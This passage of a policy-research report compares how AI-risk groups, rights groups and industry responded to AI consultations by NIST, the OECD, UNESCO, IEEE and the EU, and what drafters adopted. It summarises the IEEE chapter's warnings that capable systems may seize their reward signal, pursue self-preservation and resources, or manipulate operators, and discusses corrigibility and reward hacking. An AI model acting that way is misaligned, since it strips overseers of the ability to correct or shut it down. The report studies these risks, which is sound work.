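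The three members from the wider list were Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind and Nicolas Miailhe of the AI Initiative, the programme through which The Future Society had written to the House of Lords. The OECD also thanked 17 other contributors, none of them from an organisation on either list.

Whether AI-risk organisations were represented therefore depends on how one classifies these three. The OECD's profile *Jack Clark* describes his work as mainly policy and safety, but it gives OpenAI's purpose as spreading the benefits of artificial general intelligence and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Harding co-led DeepMind's ethics and society unit, which was separate from its safety research. If both laboratories count as industry, only Miailhe remains, and the OECD listed his organisation as civil society.

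There is no known record of a request to the OECD from any of the three. It is unclear whether they argued for alignment, or even mentioned it, at any of the four meetings.

Civil society's part is better documented. Marc Rotenberg, president of the digital-rights group EPIC, represented the OECD's civil-society advisory committee in the expert group. In *Civil society remarks*, a speech to the OECD on 19 November, Rotenberg (2018) put forward the Universal Guidelines for AI, a human-rights framework that he said over 50 non-governmental organisations and 200 experts had endorsed. EPIC later claimed in *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* that civil society had played "a key role" in developing the principles. This is EPIC's assessment of its own side, but EPIC did have more access than its written record of one response in three consultations suggests.

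Civil society was also better represented relative to business in the OECD's expert group than in NIST's open call. The group had seven members from business and three from civil society, whereas NIST received 12 submissions from business for each one from civil society. The OECD has standing advisory committees for business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community, and each had people in the group. In an open call, the organisations with the most staff can send the most submissions. AI-risk organisations had no committee of their own, so they depended on a personal invitation or another group's seat.

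### UNESCO's public consultation

UNESCO also began with a small group. Its director-general appointed 24 experts, who served in their individual capacities, according to a speaker in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2020* (2020). UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) says they wrote the first version in six weeks in spring 2020. UNESCO then opened it to the public.

The consultation had three parts: an online call that received more than 800 responses, regional video meetings with more than 500 participants, and public workshops where about 500 people could discuss the text. UNESCO reported over 50,000 comments from the whole process, although the speaker at the forum attributed them all to the online part, which would mean an average of about 60 comments per response. Each comment was a remark on some part of the text, so the 800 responses are the figure comparable to NIST's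 97 entries.

Only a few respondents are known by name. IFACCA (2020), a federation of arts councils, relayed UNESCO's announcement that Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Stanford University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had taken part. Global Partners Digital, a civil-society group, announced its own reply in *GPD responds to UNESCO consultation on ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020). No AI-risk organisation was found among the respondents or drafters, but neither a full list of respondents nor the names of the 24 experts could be located, so it is unknown whether any of these organisations took part.

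In September 2020 UNESCO sent the revised draft to its member states and asked them for comments by the end of the year. Forty-eight states and two observers replied, and UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working their proposals into the text. An organisation that had missed the summer consultation would probably have needed a government to submit its comments.

The preamble of the September draft mentions earlier sets of AI principles, including those of the OECD and the Partnership on AI. It also mentions IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the guidance that contains the chapter from Bourgon's committee. It omits the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017.

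### The IEEE committee on general AI and superintelligence

IEEE is a professional association of engineers with over 400,000 members. It is not a public body, so this report's main series excludes its calls for comment. More than a hundred people, working in committees, wrote the first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). One committee dealt with the "safety and beneficence" of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

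At least one committee member, Bourgon, came from an AI-risk organisation, and he is the only one confirmed here. The biography naming him as a member dates from January 2019, but it uses a name for the IEEE initiative that the organisers had dropped by December 2017, so he had probably been on the committee since the earlier versions of the text.

The chapter also draws heavily on these organisations' work. It cites Bostrom throughout, refers readers to two papers on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, and recommends work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, where the Center for Human-Compatible AI is based.

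The chapter begins with wrongly specified objectives, a problem the committee expected to become more dangerous as systems became more capable. A system might take control of the signal that rewards it, fail in conditions unlike its training, or cause damage while experimenting. The committee also cited an argument that a sufficiently capable system will, by default, try to acquire resources and preserve itself, because both help with almost any goal.

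It asked research teams to pursue five aims:

- contribute to research on these safety problems;
- understand a system's reasoning at least well enough to be sure that it will avoid such failures;
- build secure environments for testing systems that may be dangerous;
- make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar conditions or a sudden gain in their own abilities;
- make systems "corrigible", so that they help their operators shut them down or change them, or at least do not resist.

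The second group of requests concerned timing. Some methods of building AI produce systems that are much easier to align, and a team may be unable to change methods late in a project. The committee compared this with a decision by the designers of the C programming language. To save memory, they marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. A program that doesn't check the length can write past the space set aside for the text, and attackers have exploited this ever since. The committee thought the designers might have avoided the problem if they had also considered security.

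It therefore called for systems "safe by design", meaning they would need no extra restraints if everything went to plan. A system with a strong incentive to manipulate its operators would not qualify, even if its makers had blocked every way of doing so. Monitoring, restrictions and isolated computers would serve only as a backup.

Organisations working on very capable systems would also set up review boards of impartial experts. A board would follow each project from the start and agree in advance which events called for a special review. The committee suggested three such events: a system dramatically outperforms expectations, improves itself rapidly or fails to be corrigible. The first is the easiest to put into practice. Before training a model, a team could record the test score it expects, then call in the board if the result is far higher.

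The committee asked for openness about safety research and protection for researchers who report that their laboratory has fallen behind on safety. It was more cautious about other results, saying teams would have to weigh the risks of publishing them. It also wanted designs that would turn out well even if the people in charge were not especially virtuous, and encouraged developers to adopt Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should benefit all humanity.

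The IEEE chapter sets out the alignment problem and its possible consequences more fully than any of the submissions to NIST or the European Commission discussed above. The committee had seven pages for its own subject and did not have to fit its concerns into a plan for federal standards or a law on product safety. But it was addressing researchers, who could ignore it without penalty. IEEE also states, in a disclaimer in its summary of the second version, that the recommendations are the informed opinions of committee members and that it does not adopt them as its own position. Most of the requests would also have been hard to enforce. For example, the chapter defines corrigibility but gives no test for it.

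### How the public could comment on IEEE's guidance

IEEE published version 1 on 13 December 2016 and took comments by email until 6 March 2017. It promised to post the comments by 10 April and planned for its committees to consider them in Texas in June. IEEE reported over 200 pages of feedback. Privacy International, a rights group, sent its *Submission to the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence*. No full list of respondents was found, so it is not known whether any AI-risk organisation commented.

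Version 2 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in December 2017 with updates to the original sections and five new ones. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* has 73 entries, or 70 after merging repeats, and IEEE wrote that it had posted every contribution as received. No organisation on the core or wider list responded. Groups at the University of Virginia, at least some of them fourth-year engineering students, sent 16 of the entries. Other respondents included Intel, the accountancy firm EY and two digital-rights groups, Article 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

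AI-risk organisations submitted no comments on version 2, so by the measures used for the public consultations they took no part in it. But those measures don't count anyone who already co-chaired a committee and so had little reason to send it comments.

In comments to the IEEE committee, Karen Rivoire, a personnel executive, asked it to stop using the imagery of "men and robots taking over", which she considered fear-mongering. Emil Vlad, an engineer commenting on another chapter, wrote that some systems, such as those that help to fly an aircraft, cause accidents when they stop, so they need a reduced mode in which they keep working safely. His point also applies to corrigibility, because being able to switch a system off only keeps an operator safe if the world can do without the system for a while. This is a reason to ask for the power to modify a system as well as to shut it down.

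### Cihon's advice to join the standards committees

*Ethically Aligned Design* is guidance, separate from IEEE's formal standards, although it inspired several of them. Peter Cihon, a research affiliate at the Future of Humanity Institute's Center for the Governance of AI, examined the formal standards work at IEEE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). He found that ISO was mainly concerned with making markets efficient and IEEE with ethics. He warned that both might overlook safety in basic research, and that the leading AI research organisations worried about this were "conspicuously absent" from the standards work.

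He gave two examples of the attitude behind this. OpenAI's charter mentioned sharing research on standards, but only for later, when OpenAI would be publishing less of its other work. The Partnership on AI was committed to best practices, which are less formal than standards. Bourgon's role does not contradict Cihon's finding, because writing a chapter of guidance is different from sitting on a standards committee, and Cihon seems to have been thinking mainly of laboratories.

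He thought absence was a disadvantage because voluntary standards often become compulsory in practice. Governments write them into law or purchasing rules, trade treaties encourage countries to adopt them, and customers demand them. But he did not expect market demand to be enough to get standards on basic research adopted, a point his colleagues also made to NIST two months later.

Standards make an industry more efficient, so organisations that fear a race to build powerful AI could speed up its development by helping to write them. Cihon replied to this objection that standards work would have the same effect whether or not they took part. By joining, they could at least add safety practices and give competing laboratories some grounds for trusting one another. The reply is convincing if the work would go ahead at much the same pace without them.

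Cihon advised leading laboratories to build expertise in standards, either in-house or with an outside organisation. He said researchers should join the existing standards processes, and bodies such as the Partnership on AI should consider becoming formal liaisons, which can contribute to a committee and follow its work. Where the existing committees were a poor fit, he suggested that experts could draft a standard independently and then transfer it to an international body. He also called for more research on which standards AI needed and how they might spread, and wanted developers to use standards to build a culture of safety.

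His report came out in April 2019. His own centre wrote to NIST in June and again in July, when the agency was planning its role in standards, but two letters are much less than the committee work he had recommended.

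## How did their requests differ from those of civil society and industry?

AI-risk organisations, rights groups and businesses all gave detailed answers to NIST's 2019 request for information and the White Paper consultation, but rights groups and businesses had other priorities. Comparing the answers shows which requests came only from AI-risk organisations and which came from other groups too.

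### The ten submissions

The comparison covers ten submissions, six of them on the White Paper. EDRi's *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* gives the answers of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups. Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020) wrote *Submission to the European Commission on “White Paper on AI”* for the AI Now Institute, a New York University centre that studies the social effects of AI. Valenti and Beltrà (2020) wrote *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* for the Open Society European Policy Institute, the EU policy branch of the Open Society Foundations. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a network of national groups, made its general case in *Consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”*.

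On the industry side, Google's *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper* summarises the company's 45-page filing. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Submits Response to EU Commission’s AI White Paper* (2020) summarises the response from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a policy centre at the law firm.

The other four went to NIST. Two came from rights groups: CDT's *Comments of the Center for Democracy & Technology* (2019) and a comment summarised by EPIC (2019). The other two came from the Center for Data Innovation (2019) and Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives of large US companies. The Center for Data Innovation is a think tank, grouped with industry here because many businesses would have welcomed its argument.

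These ten were chosen for their prominence. Six are among the 1,215 contributions on the White Paper, and four are among the 91 responses to NIST. They can show that a group made a request, but not how common the request was among groups of its kind. The European consumers' federation BEUC (2020) and the technology association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) also answered the Commission, and including them might change some of the results. For EPIC, Liberties, Google and CIPL, the comparison relies mainly on summaries, which may omit some requests.

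The civil-society responses are not fully independent. EDRi's *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020) suggested answers for members of the public to give, and Kak and colleagues cited EDRi's recommendations in their response.

The participation table also wrongly marks Google and the Center for Democracy & Technology as "not found" for the White Paper, when both responded. *Center for Democracy & Technology’s Response to the European Commission Consultation* (2020) concentrated on fundamental rights and began with the moderation of online content. Correcting these two entries does not change the response rates in the table's final column.

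### Five questions

The multiple-choice answers to the White Paper questionnaire are a poor guide to how the groups differed. EDRi gave the top mark to five of the Commission's six concerns about AI, and Belfield and colleagues gave it to all six. EDRi, the Open Society institute and Google all answered "rather not" when asked whether a voluntary label would be useful. EDRi feared that companies would use voluntary schemes to escape accountability, while Google, which wanted lighter duties, presumably had a different reason.

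The tables therefore use what the organisations wrote in their own words. "None found" means the text or summary used here contains no such request. The last row of each table gives the AI-risk organisations' position for comparison.

**Responses to the White Paper, 2020**

| Organisation | How wide should the rules reach? | Who should check? | Any bans? | Provision for more capable systems? | Is the objective a source of harm? |
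|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDRi | Impact assessments "for all uses" | "external and independent entities" | Five uses "banned by default" | None found | None found |
| Kak and colleagues, for AI Now | By impact, "irrespective of the sector" | Outside auditors, with public involvement | Yes, including emotion recognition in "all important decisions" | No, doubted robustness "in the foreseeable future" | In part, "optimized over a narrow set of metrics" |
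| Valenti and Beltrà, for Open Society | "all types of uses that present risks to people" | Independent assessors, never the provider | "a list of prohibited uses" | None found | None found |
| Liberties | Impact assessments for "all AI applications" | "Democratic oversight", with no assessor named | Some types "banned outright" | None found | None found |
| Google | A "more carefully nuanced definition" of high risk | Existing regulators, otherwise "self-assessment" | None found | None found | None found |
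| CIPL, in Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary | "minimal, risk-based and layered" | Companies, with regulators consulted on "the most risky AI uses" | None found | None found | None found |
| AI-risk organisations | More levels of risk, and cover for general systems | Independent testing centres | Possibly, if AI lacks human control | Yes | Yes, goals achieved "too well" |

**Responses to NIST's request, 2019**

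| Organisation | How wide should the rules reach? | Who should check? | Any bans? | Provision for more capable systems? | Is the objective a source of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | "a broadly applicable framework" for agencies | "Internal or independent evaluators" | None found | No, general AI "not particularly ripe for standardization" | No, harm comes from missing "stated goals" |
| EPIC | Two sets of general principles for US policy | None found | Yes, through the principles it endorsed | In part, a duty to end systems that "spin out of control" | None found |
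| Center for Data Innovation | Technical standards before "any future oversight" | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Business Roundtable | By sector, without "overly prescriptive frameworks" | Measures developed by the private sector | None found | No, warned against "premature standards setting" | None found |
| AI-risk organisations | Research and development as well as products | Independent auditors, or developers' declarations | None found | Yes | Yes |

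The second table includes almost no bans, but this is weak evidence of what those organisations would have supported, because NIST had asked about technical standards and tools.

### Whether to use AI at all

All four civil-society responses to the White Paper asked for bans. EDRi wanted to ban predictive policing, lethal autonomous weapons, indiscriminate biometric surveillance, the analysis of people's emotions and identity traits, and the use of AI to decide who receives essential public services. Kak and colleagues also wanted to ban the use of AI for fossil-fuel exploration and for tracking climate refugees at borders.

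The bans that rights groups requested covered particular uses of AI, mostly by governments and mostly already under way. The Future of Life Institute had instead linked possible bans to a lack of human control over the system. Officials could have drafted the rights groups' bans much more easily than the institute's.

Even a ban on a named use depends on its wording. The ban EDRi proposed in its answer to the Commission would cover any AI that helps to "determine delivery" of public services. EDRi's *Can the EU make AI “trustworthy”?* (2020), published the same day, lists only AI that "solely" determines access or delivery. Under the narrower wording, a benefits office could keep its system by having a clerk approve each result. Kak and colleagues warned the Commission about this distinction, because people who supervise an algorithm often cannot tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

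The rights groups also questioned the White Paper's aim of spreading AI. EDRi rated the promotion of AI in the public sector one out of five, the lowest mark. Kak and colleagues wrote that nobody should presume an AI technology is needed or beneficial without proof. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had asked developers only to publish possible side effects, not to prove the product was worth having.

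The Commission had argued that regulation would give people the confidence to adopt AI. Liberties called it dangerous to value rights and the rule of law for how they might help sell European products. The Centre for the Governance of AI made the commercial argument, writing that trustworthy technology "contributes to the long-term competitiveness of the European AI sector". It added that accidents and misuse could destroy the trust the industry needed. It mentioned Europeans' safety and rights first, and may have used the commercial argument because the Commission already accepted it. Even so, its reasoning here was closer to Google's than to Liberties'.

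### Goals and future systems

The AI-risk organisations differed most from civil society and industry in treating a system's objective as a possible source of harm. CDT listed reliability among its main concerns and defined an unreliable model as one that fails to meet its stated goals. The boat-racing program would count as reliable under this definition because it met its stated goal very well.

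The tests CDT requested would still have caught some harm from badly chosen goals. It asked NIST to help develop tests for disparate impact, which occurs when a system disadvantages people of a particular race, gender or other protected group, whatever its designers intended. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators already treated a group's selection rate as a warning sign of disparate impact if it was below four fifths of the highest group's rate.

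If a hypothetical hiring model selected 30 of 100 male applicants and 18 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate would be 60% of the men's. The model would need investigating even if it predicted job performance as accurately as its makers promised. The test works because the law sets a standard independent of the system's own objective. CDT acknowledged that testers often lack data on race and have to infer it, which introduces errors.

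The AI-risk organisations had no comparable standard for an algorithm that changes what millions of people read or believe. They could have used disparate-impact testing as a model, since it measures results without requiring developers to state every human value in advance. But it covers only harms that a society has already defined.

Only Kak and colleagues came close to the argument about objectives. They warned that closed software "optimized over a narrow set of metrics", such as prediction accuracy, could lead to disastrous outcomes when used on a large scale. They gave the example of Facebook's advertising system, which researchers had found to discriminate by race and gender. They also listed inadequate specifications among the common causes of AI failures. They proposed opening the software to outside auditors, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI wanted to change how machines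 learn what people want.

They also criticised AI safety research as "too narrowly focused on technological fixes". They preferred the approach of aerospace and nuclear engineering, which considers the organisation and people around a machine as well as the machine itself. The criticism applies fairly well to the joint letter's proposed certificates for robust training, but less well to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's studies of users or Belfield and colleagues' warnings about human oversight.

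The groups also differed over future systems. AI Now doubted that machine learning would become robust enough for safety-critical uses in the foreseeable future, so it worried that officials would trust weak systems too much. The AI-risk organisations shared that worry but also wanted preparation for much stronger systems. CDT set general AI aside in one sentence, though it noted, citing work by José Hernández-Orallo, that researchers were moving towards tests of general ability. Hernández-Orallo signed the Cambridge-led response to the White Paper a year later.

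EPIC made the clearest civil-society request about loss of control. It urged NIST to adopt the Universal Guidelines for AI, the human-rights framework it had also promoted to the OECD and, in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), to the National Science Foundation. In a later comment to the Council of Europe, EPIC (2019) highlighted three of the guidelines' principles. One prohibits secret profiling, another prohibits "unitary scores", which rate a person for all purposes at once, and the third requires the termination of AI systems that "spin out of control".

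An AI-risk organisation could readily have supported this third principle. It places a duty on whoever runs the system, and a regulator can enforce that duty. But it assumes that the operator will notice the problem and still be able to stop the system. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's assistance game addressed the operator's ability to stop the system by giving the system a reason to let a person switch it off.

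### The line between high risk and the rest

AI-risk and civil-society groups both rejected the Commission's division between high-risk AI and everything else, but they wanted different replacements. The AI-risk organisations mainly asked for more levels of risk. EDRi and Liberties (2020) wanted every system assessed for its effects on fundamental rights. Valenti and Beltrà wanted rules for every use that posed a risk to people, with a separate regime for the public sector.

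A law could do both, with a basic assessment for all systems and heavier duties at each higher level of risk. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* suggests something similar. It calls risk "a continuum" and treats the Commission's requirements as good design principles for any AI, to be applied more strictly as the risk increases.

CIPL also opposed rigid categories, so groups that disliked the two-way split were not necessarily allies. It wanted companies to assess each use in its context and to be able to rebut a presumption that the use was high-risk. Companies would also weigh the benefits and the "reticence risk", meaning the harm from not using a technology. A hospital, for example, might count the patients it would fail to diagnose if it rejected a new tool. EDRi and CIPL agreed that the sector was a poor way to judge risk, but EDRi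 wanted to widen the law's reach and CIPL wanted to keep regulation minimal.

An example from Kak and colleagues shows why a sector or a technique can be a poor guide for regulation. The Gale–Shapley algorithm takes two ranked lists, such as students' preferences and schools' priorities, and matches them so that no student and school would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Its use in placing medical graduates in hospitals has raised little concern, but critics said it worsened segregation when New York City used it to assign pupils to schools. The algorithm met its specification in both cases. Kak and colleagues concluded that the law should depend on the context, but an alignment researcher could equally have used the case to argue that the specification left out something people cared about.

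The widest disagreement was over the definition of AI. According to Rappler, Google complained that the Commission's definition "effectively puts all contemporary software potentially in scope". Kak and colleagues defined a regulated system as one that uses automated reasoning to aid or replace a human decision. They objected even to a New York City task force's suggestion that spreadsheets might be exempt, because officials had used spreadsheets to automate harmful decisions. The AI-risk organisations were more concerned that general-purpose products would fall outside rules written for single sectors.

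Another possible exemption was for small companies. EDRi opposed lighter treatment for them and cited Clearview AI, a small company that had built a huge facial-recognition database. The Centre for the Governance of AI had suggested that small companies could face less regulation if the law took account of scale. The two positions are compatible if scale means the number of people a system affects, since Clearview's product would then count as large-scale.

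### Who should do the checking

Google asked the Commission to use existing rules and regulators wherever possible. It said new rules should fill only specific gaps and "build on existing legislation", according to extracts in Insurance Journal (2020). This has some merit, since a medical regulator already knows how to judge a diagnostic device and a second assessment could duplicate its work. For cases that existing law did not clearly cover, which were probably rare, Google wanted official guidance and "robust upfront self-assessment", possibly followed by further scrutiny after launch.

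Belfield and colleagues, like civil-society groups, opposed self-assessment. Valenti and Beltrà wrote that providers should never assess their own compliance, especially if the Commission kept the high-risk approach. Kak and colleagues said that self-assessment of risk under the EU's data-protection law had left large loopholes. The Future of Life Institute also resisted lighter duties, by opposing two defences against liability. These organisations, at least, shared a position against industry.

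They disagreed on what should replace self-assessment. Belfield and colleagues preferred the Commission's proposed testing centres. Kak and colleagues wanted algorithmic impact assessments "rather than" conformity assessments. The people affected would take part before development began and could conclude that nobody should build the system. Community members who served on decision-making bodies would be paid. A testing centre could find a technical fault that residents would miss, but it would probably not consider whether a town needed the system.

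The AI-risk and civil-society groups agreed more on what inspectors should be able to see. Kak and colleagues at AI Now wanted outside access to the software libraries and online services that companies use to build AI systems, and the Cambridge researchers wanted testing centres to be able to inspect general-purpose components. On computing, AI Now wanted cloud companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions, and the Cambridge group wanted developers to record the computing power used for each high-risk system.

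The AI-risk organisations opposed industry less in the United States. Business Roundtable told NIST to build on private-sector work and let industry develop definitions and best practices. In their joint letter, the AI-risk organisations also accepted that companies should lead and the government should fill the gaps. The Center for Data Innovation argued that rules written before the technical standards existed would be arbitrary and ineffective. CSET had similarly argued that research should come before safety standards.

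The digital-rights group CDT was more sceptical of industry leading the work on standards than the AI-risk organisations were. It asked NIST to set standards through its own open processes, because these could include a wider range of interests than industry-led efforts. It also wanted everyone to have free access to government-supported standards.

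## Did the drafters adopt what they asked for?

NIST's final plan of August 2019 includes, word for word, a sentence that AI-risk organisations had proposed three weeks earlier. No other full sentence of theirs is known to appear unchanged in an official text. Later texts partly match several of their other requests, but some of those ideas had many other supporters.

### How to tell whether a request had influence

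Officials rarely explain why they changed a draft, so readers have to judge influence from the documents. The organisation must have made its request before the officials wrote the passage. Matching wording is better evidence than a matching idea, because many people can reach the same idea independently. If many groups asked for the same rule, it is harder to credit any one of them, because the officials would have received the request anyway. The officials may also name the submission as their source.

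Only the timing is essential. Identical wording can come from a shared source, and officials often borrow text without giving credit. The test misses some influence, such as a private conversation or a submission that persuaded officials to keep a rule they were about to drop.

Outsiders also cannot tell what each response changed in NIST's July 2019 draft, because there was no earlier version to compare it with. NIST said the draft reflected responses to its request for information, a workshop and comments from federal agencies. It credited two respondents, the Center for Data Innovation and IEEE, and quoted them at length in both the draft and the final plan. None of the quotations in the final plan comes from an AI-risk organisation.

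### What NIST changed between July and August

In the July draft, NIST listed two points on which the people it had consulted seemed to agree: that the place of ethics in standards should depend on the degree of risk to humans, and that standards on personal information should cover privacy. The final plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), adds a third, that standards should support AI systems that "function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles". The 18-word sentence that makes this point is identical to one in the joint submission from the Center for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and their partners.

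The timing and wording fit, so NIST very probably copied the sentence from the submission. But the signatories themselves told NIST that the idea was one of the OECD's principles, which the US government had endorsed, and that several responses to the earlier request had echoed it. The draft also already asked for standards that addressed monitoring AI systems "throughout the entire product lifecycle". NIST could therefore accept the sentence with little change to its position, and might have made the same point without the submission.

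NIST's response to all ten requested changes was mixed:

| Change requested in July | NIST's final text | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix matching standards to the entries in two tables | Footnotes with examples for some entries | No |
| Delete the sentence leaving decisions about risk to system owners | Same sentence, with two additions | In part |
| Note that work on ethics, governance and privacy standards is under way | No such sentence in the passage | No |
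| Stop tying ethics to the degree of risk | Ethics tied to "type, likelihood, degree, and consequence" of risk | No |
| Say that standards should support robust, secure and safe systems | Identical sentence | Yes |
| Add fairness and accountability to the features of trustworthy AI | Accountability and objectivity, but not fairness | In part |
| Add security to the purposes of testing | "Security" in the requested place | Yes |
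| Have auditing tools record the broader consequences of using a system | Tools to document gaps between predicted and achieved outcomes | In part |
| Refer to buying "safe and trustworthy" products | No such words | No |
| Call for a "principled, but flexible" approach | "Be flexible" | No |

NIST adopted two of the ten changes in full and three in part. One of the partial changes concerned a sentence that let owners decide which risks to accept. The signatories had objected that it ignored existing regulations and the effects on other people. NIST kept the sentence but added users alongside owners and ended it with "within existing regulations and policies". It also added a reference to individuals, communities and society to the sentence about managing risk. These additions answered much of the objection, although owners and users would still decide which risks to accept.

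NIST had also received an opposing comment. Gwynne Kostin, commenting for the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, called the passage containing the sentence "an important caveat". NIST may have been looking for wording that both commenters could accept.

The new text on auditing comes closest to addressing the problem of wrong objectives. The makers of the boat-racing program predicted that it would win races, so a record of the gap between prediction and outcome would have exposed the fault. Such a record would not help if the makers had correctly predicted an outcome that harmed other people, which is why the signatories had asked the drafters to include broader consequences.

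Microsoft did at least as well, with close counterparts in the final plan for six or more of its 16 comments. NIST added, in nearly the same words, Microsoft's points that many kinds of organisation develop standards and that existing technology standards also apply to AI. It also named two privacy standards that Microsoft had suggested for a footnote and removed "for AI standardization" from an appendix title, as Microsoft had recommended. Other commenters may have asked for some of the same changes, so the two success rates do not show who had more influence, but they show that NIST was willing to copy useful text from many people and gave the joint submission no special treatment.

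NIST clearly preferred Microsoft's view on ethics. The signatories wanted every standards process to include ethical considerations from the start. Microsoft wanted specialists in law and ethics to deal with them, because engineers writing technical standards could not be expected to. NIST included a sentence making Microsoft's point immediately before its list of three agreed points.

The final plan omits the Center for Human-Compatible AI's argument that people cannot write down everything they want from a machine. In a new footnote, NIST advised organisations to "consider and articulate the values" that their products should embody and then develop systems that incorporate them. This is close to the "standard model" of fixed objectives that the center had called a mistake. NIST also wanted standards to account for human values during development and testing, but did not suggest that a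 system should remain uncertain about those values.

NIST did add to the draft a request that documented examples of AI use describe the practical implications for the people affected. This partly resembles the center's proposed reports on side effects, but the examples were for people writing standards, and NIST did not ask developers to publish such reports for their own products.

OpenAI's proposed standard for forecasts is also missing, although the plan's appendix of tools lists OpenAI's Gym software for training and comparing learning algorithms. Both versions include testbeds, which OpenAI and the joint letter had requested before the July draft. However, NIST described them by quoting a 2015 report on cybersecurity research, and neither version proposed the national facility that the organisations wanted.

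NIST acknowledged comments only in general terms. The plan mentions the request for information, a workshop with more than 400 participants and the review of the draft. NIST's announcement described those who commented on the draft as organisations in industry, academia and government.

### The White House warning about goals

The Office of Management and Budget's draft memorandum of January 2020 stated the alignment problem much more clearly than anything in NIST's plan. OMB warned that an AI system's pursuit of its defined goals might "diverge from the underlying or original human intent" and have unintended consequences, including for safety and civil rights. The Future of Life Institute and partner organisations were commenting on a draft that already contained this warning, so their comment cannot have caused it.

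An earlier submission could have done so in principle, since the Center for Human-Compatible AI had explained the problem to NIST seven months before. But its letter went to a different agency and used different words, and no known document links it to OMB's draft. OMB's officials could also have found the idea in the research literature.

The final memorandum of November 2020 appears to have kept the warning, since the Future of Life Institute later quoted it to NIST as OMB's guidance. No one is known to have asked OMB to remove the warning, so it isn't reasonable to conclude that supportive comments helped to protect it, though they might have.

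### From the White Paper to the EU AI Act

The Commission received the White Paper responses by June 2020 and proposed a law on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states then negotiated changes and adopted the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) in 2024. The White Paper serves as the earlier version of the text, but was only an outline, and many people inside and outside the EU institutions worked on the law over those four years.

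| Request | Proposal, 2021 | Act, 2024 | Can the AI-risk organisations take credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several levels of risk | Four levels | Four levels, plus rules for general-purpose models | Cannot be assigned |
| Monitoring after sale | Duty for makers of high-risk systems | Same duty | Cannot be assigned |
| Incident reporting | Duty to report serious incidents to authorities | Same duty, with shorter deadlines for the gravest cases | Cannot be assigned |
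| Records of computing power | Part of the technical file for high-risk systems | Same, plus records for general-purpose models | Plausible for Belfield and colleagues |
| Independent assessment before sale | Self-assessment for most listed uses | Self-assessment for most listed uses | No, the request failed |

### Risk levels and bans

The White Paper divided AI into high-risk uses and everything else. The proposal had four levels: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems such as chatbots whose makers must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and everything else. The four levels are much closer to what both the Future of Life Institute and Belfield and colleagues had requested.

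But the European Commission did not need the submission to think of more risk levels, because other models already existed. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had published a five-level scheme in 2019, and the Future of Life Institute itself pointed out that the European Commission had already referred to it. The institute also reminded officials that EU law on medical devices had four risk classes, with 22 criteria for choosing between them.

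The bans in the Act also resemble the rights groups' requests more than the institute's. They include bans on social scoring, some predictive policing, the mass collection of facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The institute had suggested a possible ban on systems that people cannot control or whose alignment they cannot predict, but none of the Act's bans is based on either criterion.

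### Monitoring and incidents

The law requires makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse information about how those systems perform after sale. The AI-risk organisations had asked for this, but EU law already required it for medical devices, so they cannot claim the credit. The law requires less reassessment of systems that keep learning than the organisations had asked for or the White Paper had suggested.

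Under Article 43 of the Act, a high-risk system does not need a new assessment when it learns in ways its maker planned and documented at the first one. If the institute's cleaning robot were a high-risk product, its maker could declare in advance how each robot would adapt to its office, and the robots could then learn within that description for years without a new assessment. Certificates from outside assessors expire after four or five years, but most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists don't need one.

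Under the Act, makers must report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days in ordinary cases, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for the most widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge researchers had also wanted a shared database that other developers could learn from. In their 2021 feedback on the proposal, Clarke and colleagues asked for an anonymised one, which they thought the Commission could easily build from the reports. The Act does not require such a database. It defines serious incidents by harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Makers would therefore not have to report a system that scored highly in an unintended way but caused no such harm, although researchers on reward hacking want to collect such cases as early warnings.

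### Computing power

The best case that an AI-risk submission influenced the EU text concerns records of computing power. Belfield and colleagues asked for these records in 2020, in the only one of the three AI-risk submissions on the White Paper to do so. A year later the Commission's proposal used similar wording when it required the technical file for a high-risk system to describe the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate it.

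The Commission did not name the researchers as its source, and another of the 1,215 contributions may have made the same request. Even if the researchers did persuade the Commission, it may not have been through their written submission. Clarke and colleagues also reported "many useful discussions with the Commission" and a presentation at a 2020 meeting of its AI Alliance, a forum for people interested in AI policy.

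The Act keeps these records and also sets a threshold for computing power. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and gives its provider extra duties, including testing the model and reducing risks to society as a whole. Negotiators added these rules after the 2021 proposal, during a much wider debate about models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Cambridge researchers had asked the Commission in 2021 to consider how to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems, but by the end of the negotiations many others also wanted rules for such systems.

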